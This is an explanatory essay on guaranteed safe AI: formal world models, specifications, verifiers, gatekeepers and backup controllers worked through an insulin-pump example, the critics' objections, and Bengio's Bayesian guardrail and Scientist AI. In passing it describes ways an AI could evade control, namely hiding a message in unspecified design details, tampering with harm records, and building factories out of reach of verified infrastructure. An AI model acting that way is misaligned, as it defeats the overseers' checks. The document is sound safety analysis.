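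davidad accepted the objection that interpretability research cannot be relied on to avoid the limits of testing, because a useful network will always be larger than people's understanding of it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but the best strategies are beyond any human player. He therefore wanted people to understand the world model, which is the equivalent of the rules, and to leave the strategy to a program that checks the entire network, including the parts no one understands.

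These arguments establish that tests and partial understanding can't provide a guarantee, but they don't settle whether proofs can provide a useful one. Dalrymple and colleagues present their approach as part of a portfolio that still includes testing. People would also need tests to find out how good the world model is.

### Three ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

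| Component | Lowest level | In between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | A learned simulator that nobody can read, then models of cause and effect that experts have audited, then models proved to agree with the laws of physics | No particular model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
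| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Specifications that AI systems learn from data or that people write and audit | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Increasingly thorough tests, then methods that approach the right answer as they use more computing time | A proof, or a proved limit on the probability of a violation |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees require one of the top three levels of verifier. The world model, specification and verifier can be at quite different levels, though, and a high level for one doesn't make up for a low level for another. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 had a verifier near the top level but no world model, so the proofs covered the advice the networks gave and not the distance between the aircraft. Likewise, a perfect proof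 about a learned simulator would cover only the simulator, not the world it simulates.

For an insulin pump, the realistic aim is a patient model that experts have audited. The next level up would require deriving from physics how a person's body responds to insulin, which nobody can do.

The world model needs only enough detail to decide whether the specification holds, and it can allow for a range of possibilities where people don't know something. Critics soon disputed that even this was feasible for the physical world. A very small model is the easiest way to see how much a range can do and what its drawbacks are.

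### The pump with numbers

Suppose that a wearer's glucose is 8 millimoles per litre and that the pump's software wants to give *d* units of insulin. The three components are:

- **World model:** each unit lowers her glucose by some amount *k* between 1 and 2, and nothing else changes it.
- **Specification:** her glucose never falls below 4.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks whether a dose meets the specification for every *k* the model allows.

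After *d* units her glucose is 8 − *kd*. This is lowest when *k* is 2, so the specification holds for every *k* exactly when 8 − 2*d* ≥ 4, or *d* ≤ 2. The verifier therefore accepts any dose up to 2 units. If the software proposes 3 units, the verifier can return a counterexample, since *k* = 2 would bring her glucose down to 2. A dose of 2 units would leave it between 4 and 6.

Suppose that she goes for a run after the pump has given her 2 units, and that running makes each unit lower her glucose by 3. Her glucose falls to 8 − 6 = 2, low enough that she may become confused or lose consciousness. The proof is still valid, because it covered only values of *k* between 1 and 2, but it didn't protect her because the model left out running.

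The obvious fix is to let *k* range from 1 to 3, which lowers the largest admissible dose to about 1.33 units. This protects her on her runs, but her treatment is slightly worse the rest of the time. On a quiet day, when *k* is 1, the dose leaves her at about 6.7 instead of 6. If the model also has to cover illness, alcohol and a badly placed needle, the range grows and the largest admissible dose shrinks, to half a unit if *k* can reach 8 and to zero if the model rules nothing out.

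### Uncertainty about the probabilities

A less drastic fix is to use probabilities, since she doesn't run after every dose. The specification could then allow a small chance of going below 4, say 10 per cent. That is far too high for a real pump but keeps the numbers simple.

This works only if the probabilities are right. The builders of the earlier model, in which *k* is between 1 and 2, might have no evidence about which values are more likely, and so treat them all as equally likely. The verifier would then approve a dose of 2.1 units, because it takes her below 4 only if *k* is above about 1.9, which has a probability of 9.5 per cent in the model. But if her body always responds with *k* = 2, every such dose takes her to 3.8.

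The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. A fair coin is a case of risk. With a bent coin that nobody has tossed, one might be willing to say only that heads has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent this second kind, now called Knightian uncertainty, alongside ordinary probabilities. Their formal definition uses a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all taken seriously. The guarantee then has to hold for each one:

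for every distribution *P* in the set, *P*(violation) ≤ *p*.

In the pump example, the set would contain every probability distribution over values of *k* from 1 to 2, including the one in which *k* is always 2. The verifier would therefore still reject 2.1 units and accept 2.

A credal set can still reflect what people do know. Suppose the wearer's records show that she runs after 2 to 8 per cent of doses, and that *k* is 3 when she runs and between 1 and 2 when she doesn't. A dose of 2 units breaks the limit only when she runs, so the chance of breaking it is at most 8 per cent and the verifier admits the dose. If the records were poorer and the range went up to 15 per cent, the verifier would admit at most 1.33 units. Pure worst-case reasoning would allow at most 1.33 units in both cases, because it ignores how rarely she runs.

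Another reason to use a set of models is that a capable AI planner searching for whatever scores best in one model will tend to find the places where that model is wrong. If a plan has to satisfy every model in a large set, a harmful plan fails as long as at least one model represents the harm. A reader who posted a summary of this hope under davidad's plan also pointed out that the set has to be wide enough to contain something close to reality, but narrow enough that some useful plan passes. The reader thought that if this balance was possible, a small example should exist to demonstrate it, and reported that davidad agreed and had it on his list.

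Knightian uncertainty doesn't help with possibilities that nobody has thought of. The runner, for example, was safe only after somebody had included running in the model. Kolly and Segerie point out that Knightian uncertainty covers "known unknowns", such as a market crash that everyone knows could happen but to which nobody can assign a probability.

They also describe a practical obstacle. Davidad's plan requires experts from every field to read the world model and correct it, but the version of the theory it uses, infra-Bayesianism, was very difficult. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood it.

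### A thousand doses

Any realistic model will sometimes be wrong, so one can try to limit how often. Suppose the pump's model fails with probability at most 0.001 for each dose, where failing means that *k* falls outside its range.

The simplest way to limit the total risk is to add up the separate risks. For 1,000 doses this gives

1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

For a pump that doses every five minutes, the upper bound on the probability that the model fails at least once reaches 1 after about three and a half days. This bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

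The calculation's pessimism is justified. Suppose the wearer will go for exactly one run during those thousand doses, and the run is equally likely to follow any of them. The probability of a run after each dose is only 0.001, yet the model is certain to fail once.

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give is somewhat better because it makes a stronger assumption. If the risk of the model failing at each dose, given that it has held so far, is at most 0.001, the probability that it holds for all 1,000 doses is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which few people would call a guarantee.

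These are upper limits, and the actual risk may be lower. Some of the failures would do no harm, for instance if glucose was high at the time. Failures also tend to share causes. If the only possible fault is a mistake in the pump's settings, present from the first dose or never, the total risk might be no higher than the risk for a single dose. But a designer who wants to rely on this has to prove it, which requires modelling the causes of the model's failures.

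Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting a guarantee to a finite period. The verifier might cover only the next few hours, then start again with a new glucose reading. New readings make each prediction more accurate, but the risks from successive periods still add up.

### An untrusted planner and a verified fallback

In Dalrymple's version, a safeguard he calls a "gatekeeper" means people don't have to trust the most capable AI in the system. Copies of a frontier model help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change, as programmers review one another's code. Other copies search for proofs, and a system goes into use only if a formally verified proof checker accepts the proof about it.

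By May 2026 the programme thought it less likely that countries would agree on gatekeepers in time, as Ammann explains in a new version of *Safeguarded AI*.

The gatekeeper can also work while the system is running, with the verifier approving or rejecting each action an AI proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a form of boxing, in which nothing leaves the AI without the verifier's approval. This rule is stricter than it sounds, because the verifier can approve only what the specification covers. An AI that designs a machine part, for example, could hide a message in details that the specification doesn't mention.

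Dalrymple proposes a simple backup controller for cases where the verifier can't find a proof in time. The backup only has to keep things safe, not do the job well. Before allowing any action, the verifier must prove that the backup could still recover afterwards. If the verifier can't prove this for the next action, the backup takes over. The proof for the previous action has already established that the backup can recover from that point.

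For the pump, the backup could simply deliver no more insulin. Insulin takes time to act, so let *G* be the wearer's current glucose and *I* the number of units that the pump has delivered but that haven't acted yet. The verifier allows a dose only if, after it,

*G* − 2*I* ≥ 4.

As insulin acts, *G* falls by at most 2 per unit, while 2*I* falls by exactly 2 per unit. Only a new dose can therefore lower the difference *G* − 2*I*, and the verifier blocks any dose that would bring it below 4. The difference starts at 4 or more, so it stays there. Because *I* is never negative, *G* also stays at 4 or more.

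This proof depends on *k* staying at or below 2, so the framework adds a monitor that compares observations with the model, as the *GlucOS* app does. Suppose the wearer has just received 2 units at a glucose of 8 and starts running. Once half a unit has acted, her glucose should be at least 7, but the sensor reads 6.5. The monitor correctly detects that the model no longer describes her and switches to the backup, which stops delivery. But this does not affect the 1.5 units that she has already received and that have yet to act. If she keeps running, they will lower her glucose by another 4.5, to 2.

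But the verifier proved the backup safe in the same model that had just failed. To be useful here, the backup needs a guarantee in a wider model than the one for normal operation. The pump could limit every dose to 1.33 units, so that stopping is enough even during a run, or it could have a way to raise glucose, such as an alarm that prompts the wearer to eat sugar. Dalrymple and colleagues also work through the example of a self-driving car with a backup system. Backups suit cars better, because slowing down and stopping is fairly safe in many situations that a model doesn't cover.

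### Safety in place of benefit

Russell co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but its central claim is about safety rather than benefit. The specification can be anything people manage to express formally, and Dalrymple and colleagues treat "provably beneficial" as only one possibility. Dalrymple had said openly that he was lowering the aim. He wanted a specification that limited some of the worst outcomes and secured a minimum of good ones, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living. He called the plan a compromise, to be followed in the long run by a more ambitious approach to values.

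A lower aim still needs careful wording. One of Dalrymple's example specifications requires the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing to be below one in ten thousand. That is sensible for an AI that balances an electricity grid, but it fails badly for an insulin pump if "doing nothing" means giving no insulin. A wearer with no other source of insulin would be harmed anyway, so none of the harm the pump did to her would count, and a pump that regularly overdosed such wearers would pass. The designer would have to compare the pump with some other treatment, which brings back the question of what the wearer would otherwise have had.

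People must be able to read the world model and the specification, but the AI that makes the decisions can remain opaque. This kind of transparency differs from what interpretability researchers pursue and is arguably easier to achieve, although a model of even one hospital could be too long for anyone to read in full.

Control comes from the gatekeeper, the backup and a time limit. Kolly and Segerie describe giving an AI a reward that turns negative if it continues past a deadline, which provides "a shutdown timer" instead of a shutdown button. Such control serves whoever writes the specification. Dalrymple acknowledged that a method for making AI provably follow arbitrary specifications could make misuse easier, and that the specifications might not represent everyone they affect. His programme therefore included work on how groups of people could agree on acceptable risks.

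Dalrymple's formula also gives "all circumstances" a definite meaning, namely the conditions in the set *I*. In the pump example, these are the values of *k* from 1 to 2. People choose the set before the proof begins, and it may not cover what happens when the wearer goes for a run.

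## The dispute over modelling the physical world, 2024 to 2026

An insulin pump's safety guarantee fails if the model of the wearer leaves out exercise. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that incomplete models like this would defeat guaranteed safe AI wherever it mattered most. He expected no strong proofs any time soon against engineered viruses, disinformation or a loss of control over AI, because nobody can precisely model the people and surroundings involved.

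He also pointed out that nobody has such proofs for existing technology. A proof that a drone can't hurt anyone would be very valuable, so if such proofs were remotely practical, several should already exist. Their absence is good evidence of how hard proofs were to produce in 2024. But his opponents were counting on AI systems to write the proofs, and it is weaker evidence of how hard that will be.

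### Symbols and machines

Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, while the threats are physical. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could use it to prove that bugs wouldn't make the program fail, but not that the rover would land safely or that every transistor would keep working during the descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. If each failure had a single cause, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

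Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that people already know the relevant laws of physics. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter answered that nobody who knew only those laws could have predicted how water freezes under pressure. Engineers mostly use models fitted to measurements at the scale they work on, and add safety margins for whatever the models miss. The commenter's objection seems right, and it means that a complete theory of physics doesn't provide a usable world model. A proof about a bridge would depend on experiments with steel, and could be wrong about conditions that nobody has tested.

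Engineers also have to choose how detailed a model to use. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six people. A commenter asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof is trivial if the model is a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, but hopeless if the model is basic physics. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but thought they could limit how likely failures are and how much damage they do.

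Aviation has come closer to a proof about physical behaviour. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, using a model of how the aircraft move. They proved part of what they wanted and used simulations to study problems that the proofs had uncovered. The model assumes that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. These assumptions are large but few, and airlines can make them true more often by training pilots and inspecting aircraft.

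### Bodies and starting conditions

DNA synthesisers make DNA to order for research and medicine, and a customer might misuse one to make part of a dangerous pathogen. In one example, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an AI system that uses a world model of how molecular structures cause disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence stays below a conservative limit.

Dickson thought that such a model was far out of reach. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from an accurate description of the person's body. In 2024 Google scientists finished a 1.4-petabyte map of about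 a millionth of a human brain. At that rate a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro objected that one can often prove something about a system without simulating it. His example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass *m*, position *x* and velocity *v*, and the spring has stiffness *k*, its motion obeys *m* d*v*/d*t* = −*kx*. Its total energy is

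*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

The rate of change of *E* is *v*(*m* d*v*/d*t* + *kx*), which is zero by the equation of motion, so the energy never changes. Since ½*kx*² can't exceed *E*, the weight always stays within √(2*E*/*k*) of the centre. With a stiffness of 8 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, it never moves more than half a metre from the centre.

This answers the objection about starting conditions well, because the engineer needs only an upper limit on the energy, not the weight's exact position. The backup rule for the insulin pump works similarly. But the method requires a quantity with a limit that the system can't exceed, and nobody knows of such a quantity for the effect of a new virus on a body or of a message on its readers.

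Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model accurately. They replied that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. But verifying safety is harder than carrying out an attack, because a verifier has to rule out every plan that would cause harm, while an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works. They also replied that any safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing depends on such assumptions too, so this is a fair defence of writing models down, but it doesn't make the models accurate enough for a guarantee.

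### Whether AI can supply the models

Dickson accepted that AI would help people find proofs but doubted that it would provide the models of the physical world in time. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain mapping, so he didn't expect adding many human-level AI experts to transform these fields soon. This is one of his weaker arguments, because a thousandfold increase in expert labour would be an enormous change in any field.

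The forecast has proved more accurate. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. AI systems have since gone well beyond that, solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but nobody has announced a predictive model of the human body like the one Dickson described. One likely reason for the difference is that software can check an attempted proof almost at once, so an AI system can learn from millions of attempts, whereas testing a model of a disease requires cells, animals or patients and often takes months.

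### What "harmless" would mean

A critic in the comments on Dickson's post called the demand for simulated bodies a straw man. The framework paper also mentions DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which is a much narrower claim. Both sides can quote the paper, because it contains both proposals. They differ in the specification, and so in what anyone would have to model:

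| The synthesiser makes a sequence only if | The proof requires a model of | It doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| it is not on an agreed list | the machine | dangerous sequences missing from the list |
| a reviewing body has signed the order | the machine and the signature scheme | mistakes by the reviewers |
| its risk of harm is below a limit, however people use it | biology and human behaviour | errors in that model or in the definition of harm |

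A proof for the first specification would be valid for any list, even an empty one. With an empty list, the machine would make whatever anyone ordered.

Omohundro favoured the second specification. Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already have committees that approve experiments, and a synthesiser could likewise reject any order without a regulator's digital signature. This is a sensible use of formal methods, but the proof would show only that the synthesiser follows the regulator's decision. Experts would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

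The third specification is closest to what people want, and one commenter explained why it is hard to write even for ordinary software. Programmers can prove that a program resists attacks because they know what the program should do, but to prove that it never damages anything else, they would have to describe everything else. A series of normal requests could trigger an unknown bug in a database on the other side of the world, whose code the proof checker doesn't have. A DNA sequence can interact with cells and organisms that people understand far less well than databases.

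A specification can also prohibit too much. Commenting on *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post by Goldhaber and Omohundro, Hatfield-Dodds asked readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that would block unsafe outcomes but allow the research of Kevin Esvelt, who studies ways to alter wild populations and to prevent pandemics. Nobody in the discussion offered one.

### Who decides what harm is

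Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely. In 2022 Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a causal definition. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative would have been and falls below a default level of welfare. Halpern later co-authored the framework paper.

Suppose a synthesis company wrongly rejects an order from a laboratory that is developing a vaccine, and some patients fall ill as a result. The company harmed them if the default is that patients get the vaccine, but only failed to help if the default is life without it. The definition is useful because it shows exactly where two people disagree, but somebody still has to choose the default.

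Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many facts about the user's life. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which nobody has for large neural networks.

Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide which risks are acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation, and they argue that written specifications would let outsiders dispute a developer's assumptions. They also suggest that AI could look for cases on which two proposed specifications disagree. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than a formula, so this could catch many mistakes, though not an omission that both specifications share.

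Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical, partly because checking even simplified claims about what a system's outputs mean is NP-complete. That is not by itself a strong reason for pessimism, since verifying neural networks is also NP-complete and current tools often manage it. Verifying that a system is "harmless" is harder because nobody has a formula for "harmless" that the tools could check.

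### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson argued that even if somebody proved that a certain synthesiser can't make anything dangerous, a buyer would still have to check that their machine matched the one in the proof. The machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a hidden extra circuit, and a full inspection would mean taking it apart. Checking is even harder for a chatbot's users, who can't see the computer that answers them. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies were unlikely to accept.

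The defenders' main answer is hardware that senses tampering and erases its own cryptographic keys. Without the keys, a synthesiser couldn't approve any order, and a computer couldn't prove to a remote user that it was running the approved program. This would reduce the need for inspection after a machine leaves the factory, but buyers would still have to trust whoever made the chip and the sensors.

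### Loose bounds and people who look for gaps

Some defenders thought Dickson had set the standard too high, since the framework allows a small probability of harm. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, less than 0.4 per cent of bridges now fail per decade, and people cross them without worrying.

Dickson replied that a machine with even a 1 per cent chance of producing a bioweapon would be of little interest, and asked for an example of a looser guarantee that would help against a serious AI threat. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need almost as detailed a model as a guarantee close to certainty. The pump is a counterexample, because a crude model with a wide range can support a strict guarantee if the dose is smaller.

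His point about attackers is stronger. Suppose a screening program wrongly approves one dangerous order in a million. If people submitted such orders at random, mistakes would be rare. But attackers can deliberately look for the orders it wrongly approves, so the average error rate is a poor measure of the risk they pose. A useful guarantee against them has to hold for every order.

The same problem affects the bridge comparison. Omohundro proposed writing engineers' design rules in the proof language Lean, so that anyone could check that an AI-designed bridge follows them. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably design one that met every rule. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary and said they would need much better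 models. Checking designs against existing rules would still be useful for catching carelessness and fraud, though that is far from controlling a superintelligence.

### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's post lists 14 projects that could advance the idea, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the framework paper because he found it too enthusiastic about formal verification, offered to bet against the lock. Omohundro said that he was arguing that such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against $10,000. The comments on *Provably Safe AI* record the terms:

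- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design, with a proof that covers mechanical picking, and at least three working copies.
- If the lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made serious attempts to pick it and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds.
- If nobody makes a serious attempt, or it's unclear whether anyone made the lock, each of them gives half his stake to charity.

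The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it beforehand.

Ignoring the charity outcome, Goldhaber should accept these odds if he thinks his chance of winning is above 1 in 11, about 9 per cent. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10 per cent because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had, but he did not concede. The first deadline is the end of December 2026, and no such lock appears to have been announced.

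A lock is about the easiest case for physical verification, because it has only a few rigid parts and one job. Even so, the discussion soon turned to the specification, and one person asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable notches would count as a pick. Omohundro suggested a design that would make this question matter less. It physically separates the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so a picker can't learn anything about the right key by probing. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built a lock, the result will be stronger evidence of how few people are working on this than of whether it can be done.

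### Learned simulators as evidence

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people probably can't write accurate models of economies, ecosystems or human users by hand. AI would have to write these models or learn them from data, and learned models are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

Learned simulators have improved quickly since then. In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported testing robot-control software in a simulator built on its video model Veo, which generates what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots and found that it could predict which versions of the software would do better. It also helped them find unsafe behaviour.

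Such a simulator is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a simulated robot closes a laptop on a pair of scissors, engineers can check whether the real one would do the same. But a robot that behaves well in every simulated run could still be dangerous in reality if the simulator omits whatever would go wrong.

Engineers can use trials to set an upper limit on a simulator's error rate. If the simulator is wrong in a fraction ε of situations, the chance that it gets all *n* independent trials right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,600 trials, this chance is below 5 per cent whenever ε is above about 0.19 per cent. If the simulator got all 1,600 right, engineers could therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 0.19 per cent.

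But this limit applies only to situations like those in the trials. Suppose the simulator's predictions are badly wrong for one plan in a million, and an AI planner compares a billion plans. About a thousand of the predictions will be badly wrong, and if some of them make a plan look better than it is, the planner may well choose one of those plans.

Rare events cause a similar difficulty. In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo announced a simulator that can generate situations its cars have hardly ever met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This could expose serious faults before anyone gets hurt. However, Waymo can't easily check whether a simulated tornado is realistic, because its cars have so rarely met a real one.

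### A synthesiser and a general agent

How much of the case against strong guarantees survives depends on the task. The table applies it to a synthesiser that makes only signed orders, and to a general-purpose AI agent that people want to keep from doing serious harm:

| Objection | Synthesiser | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are about symbols | True, but engineers can list and test most of the physical assumptions | True, and the assumptions concern anything the agent might affect |
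| Living things are too complex to model | Mostly avoided, because reviewers judge the sequence | Stands |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | Mostly avoided, because the machine needs only the order and its signature | Stands, except where a simple limit is enough |
| The machine may not match the proof | Stands, though inspection and tamper sensors help | Stands, and many users never see the machine |
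| The specification may be wrong | Mostly passes to the reviewers | Stands, because nobody can define harm precisely for every task |

Omohundro, who defends the idea, argues that formal checks between an AI system and the machines it controls could enforce safety rules that are precise but coarse. This is a good plan for synthesisers, power stations and data centres. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such checks can replace other work on AI safety, partly because developers who demanded proofs for everything would fall behind those who didn't.

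A capable agent could also avoid the protected machines. One commenter on Dickson's post imagined an AI that builds its own factories underground or off the planet. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. He hopes for designs that would require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, with networks of sensors to find any that don't. He wrote that he didn't yet understand very well how that would work.

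## Guarantees by probability: Bengio's honest predictor, 2024 to 2026

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubted that anyone could write an accurate enough model of the world. Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the framework, has been working on a version in which an AI system instead learns many rival theories from data, and the guarantee accounts for uncertainty about which theory is right.

### The cautious theory

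*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the rival theories to a committee of wise people. Every member's theory fits the evidence equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may outvote the one who is right. Going by the member who predicts the highest risk is safer, because the true risk can't be higher than that.

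In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method weights them. Each theory starts with a prior probability, its plausibility before any data arrived. The method multiplies this prior by the probability that the theory assigns to the data, then rescales the results for all theories so that they add up to 1. Each rescaled result is that theory's posterior probability.

Suppose an AI agent proposes a new dosing schedule for an insulin pump, and two theories about the wearer's body remain:

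| Theory | Posterior | Risk of harm under the theory | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Adding up the last column gives the average risk over the theories, about 0.021. The cautious rule instead picks the theory with the largest product, B, and uses its risk of 0.2. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 0.05 would allow the schedule under averaging but block it under the cautious rule. The cautious rule would keep using B's risk until B's posterior fell below about 0.005.

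Bengio and his co-authors proved that, with enough data,

risk under the true theory ≤ risk under the cautious theory.

The proof is short. The cautious theory has the largest product of posterior and risk, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior, so the cautious theory's risk must be at least as high as the true theory's.

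The bound has three main conditions:

- The true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. (The list can be infinite, as long as one could number its members.)
- The observations are independent of one another and all come from the same unchanging process.
- There is enough data for the true theory to have taken the lead for good.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Suppose B is true, but a run of misleading data has pushed its posterior down to 0.004. A's product of posterior and risk is then slightly larger than B's, so the rule uses A's risk of 0.001 when the real risk is 200 times as high.

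An agent's observations aren't independent either, because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues proved a second bound for this case. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest risk under any theory it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low.

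This works because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If that prior is 0.1, 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below 0.005, and the guardrail in the example would keep both theories. But if the true theory starts as one of a million equally plausible ones, α has to be below 5 in 100 million. The guardrail may then have to keep a great many theories, and almost any action will probably look dangerous under at least one of them.

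### A test with exploding slot machines

The 2024 paper tested these rules in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten levers, whose average rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits, so there were 1,024 possible theories. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, but any reward above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. The agent favoured levers with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games and compared several guardrails and risk limits.

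With α close to 0, the second rule kept explosions rare by rejecting almost every lever, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first rule was also very conservative, although the game violated its assumption of independent data.

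These results show how overcautious the guarantee can make the guardrail. Each theory started with a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. At that end of the range, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The paper accordingly lists limiting overcaution first among its open problems.

One "cheating" guardrail used the true theory, so it calculated the risks exactly. Deaths were still common when it allowed risks of up to 10 per cent per turn, because these add up over 25 turns.

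Another difficulty is that data about harm comes from records. The theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes *recorded* harm make the same predictions while the records are accurate. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories until the first failure. So it could block the first attempt at tampering, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

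### Scientist AI and LawZero

A guardrail of this kind needs a system that can estimate risks and has no reason to distort its estimates. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. They argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could only estimate probabilities.

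The predictor would have two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that explain the data, and an "inference machine" combines these theories to answer questions. The inference machine starts fresh with each question, so it has no memory in which to store a long-term plan.

The proposal describes three uses for Scientist AI. It could suggest experiments for scientists to carry out, choosing those most likely to settle which theory is right. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents. It could also help people work out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, since they could not trust an agent's advice on that question. In the short term, the researchers planned to adapt existing language models as guardrails. Later they would train a new system from scratch, because a model trained to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

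They also argued that the system was unlikely to adopt a theory with a hidden goal, because its prior favours short theories. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable at the start. That handicap is small when there is a lot of data, since the longer theory would make up the difference after 73 observations if it gave each one a 10 per cent higher probability than the shorter theory did. The argument therefore depends more on their other claim, that a hidden goal would make a theory's predictions worse, partly by using up computing power. They wrote that the threat of hidden goals needed more research.

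In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). It had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he had felt "desperate" about AI three years earlier but was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

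### Learning from what people say

LawZero published its formal case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in the summer of 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. They call it honest if this probability is its best approximation to the posterior, whatever effect the answer will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are misleading or the computing power is too limited.

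LawZero's argument that the predictor will be accurate starts with the training data. Suppose a manufacturer claims in a 2025 brochure that its pump never gives an overdose. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like this. LawZero would instead record that the manufacturer made the claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the pump is safe. It would enter only direct measurements, computed results and proved statements as plain facts.

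Most text would become a record of somebody saying something, so the predictor might learn only what people say. To prevent this, a second component, the "explainer", proposes unstated facts that could account for each record, and it must always include the claim itself as a possible explanation. For the brochure, the predictor must therefore estimate the probability that the pump never gives an overdose. Bengio and his co-authors expect facts to explain the records better than habits of speech do, because one fact about a pump can account for brochures, complaints and hospital records together.

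The mathematical target of training is the posterior. As computing power grows, the predictor should approach it, and cases in which the predictor is confident but the posterior isn't should become very rare.

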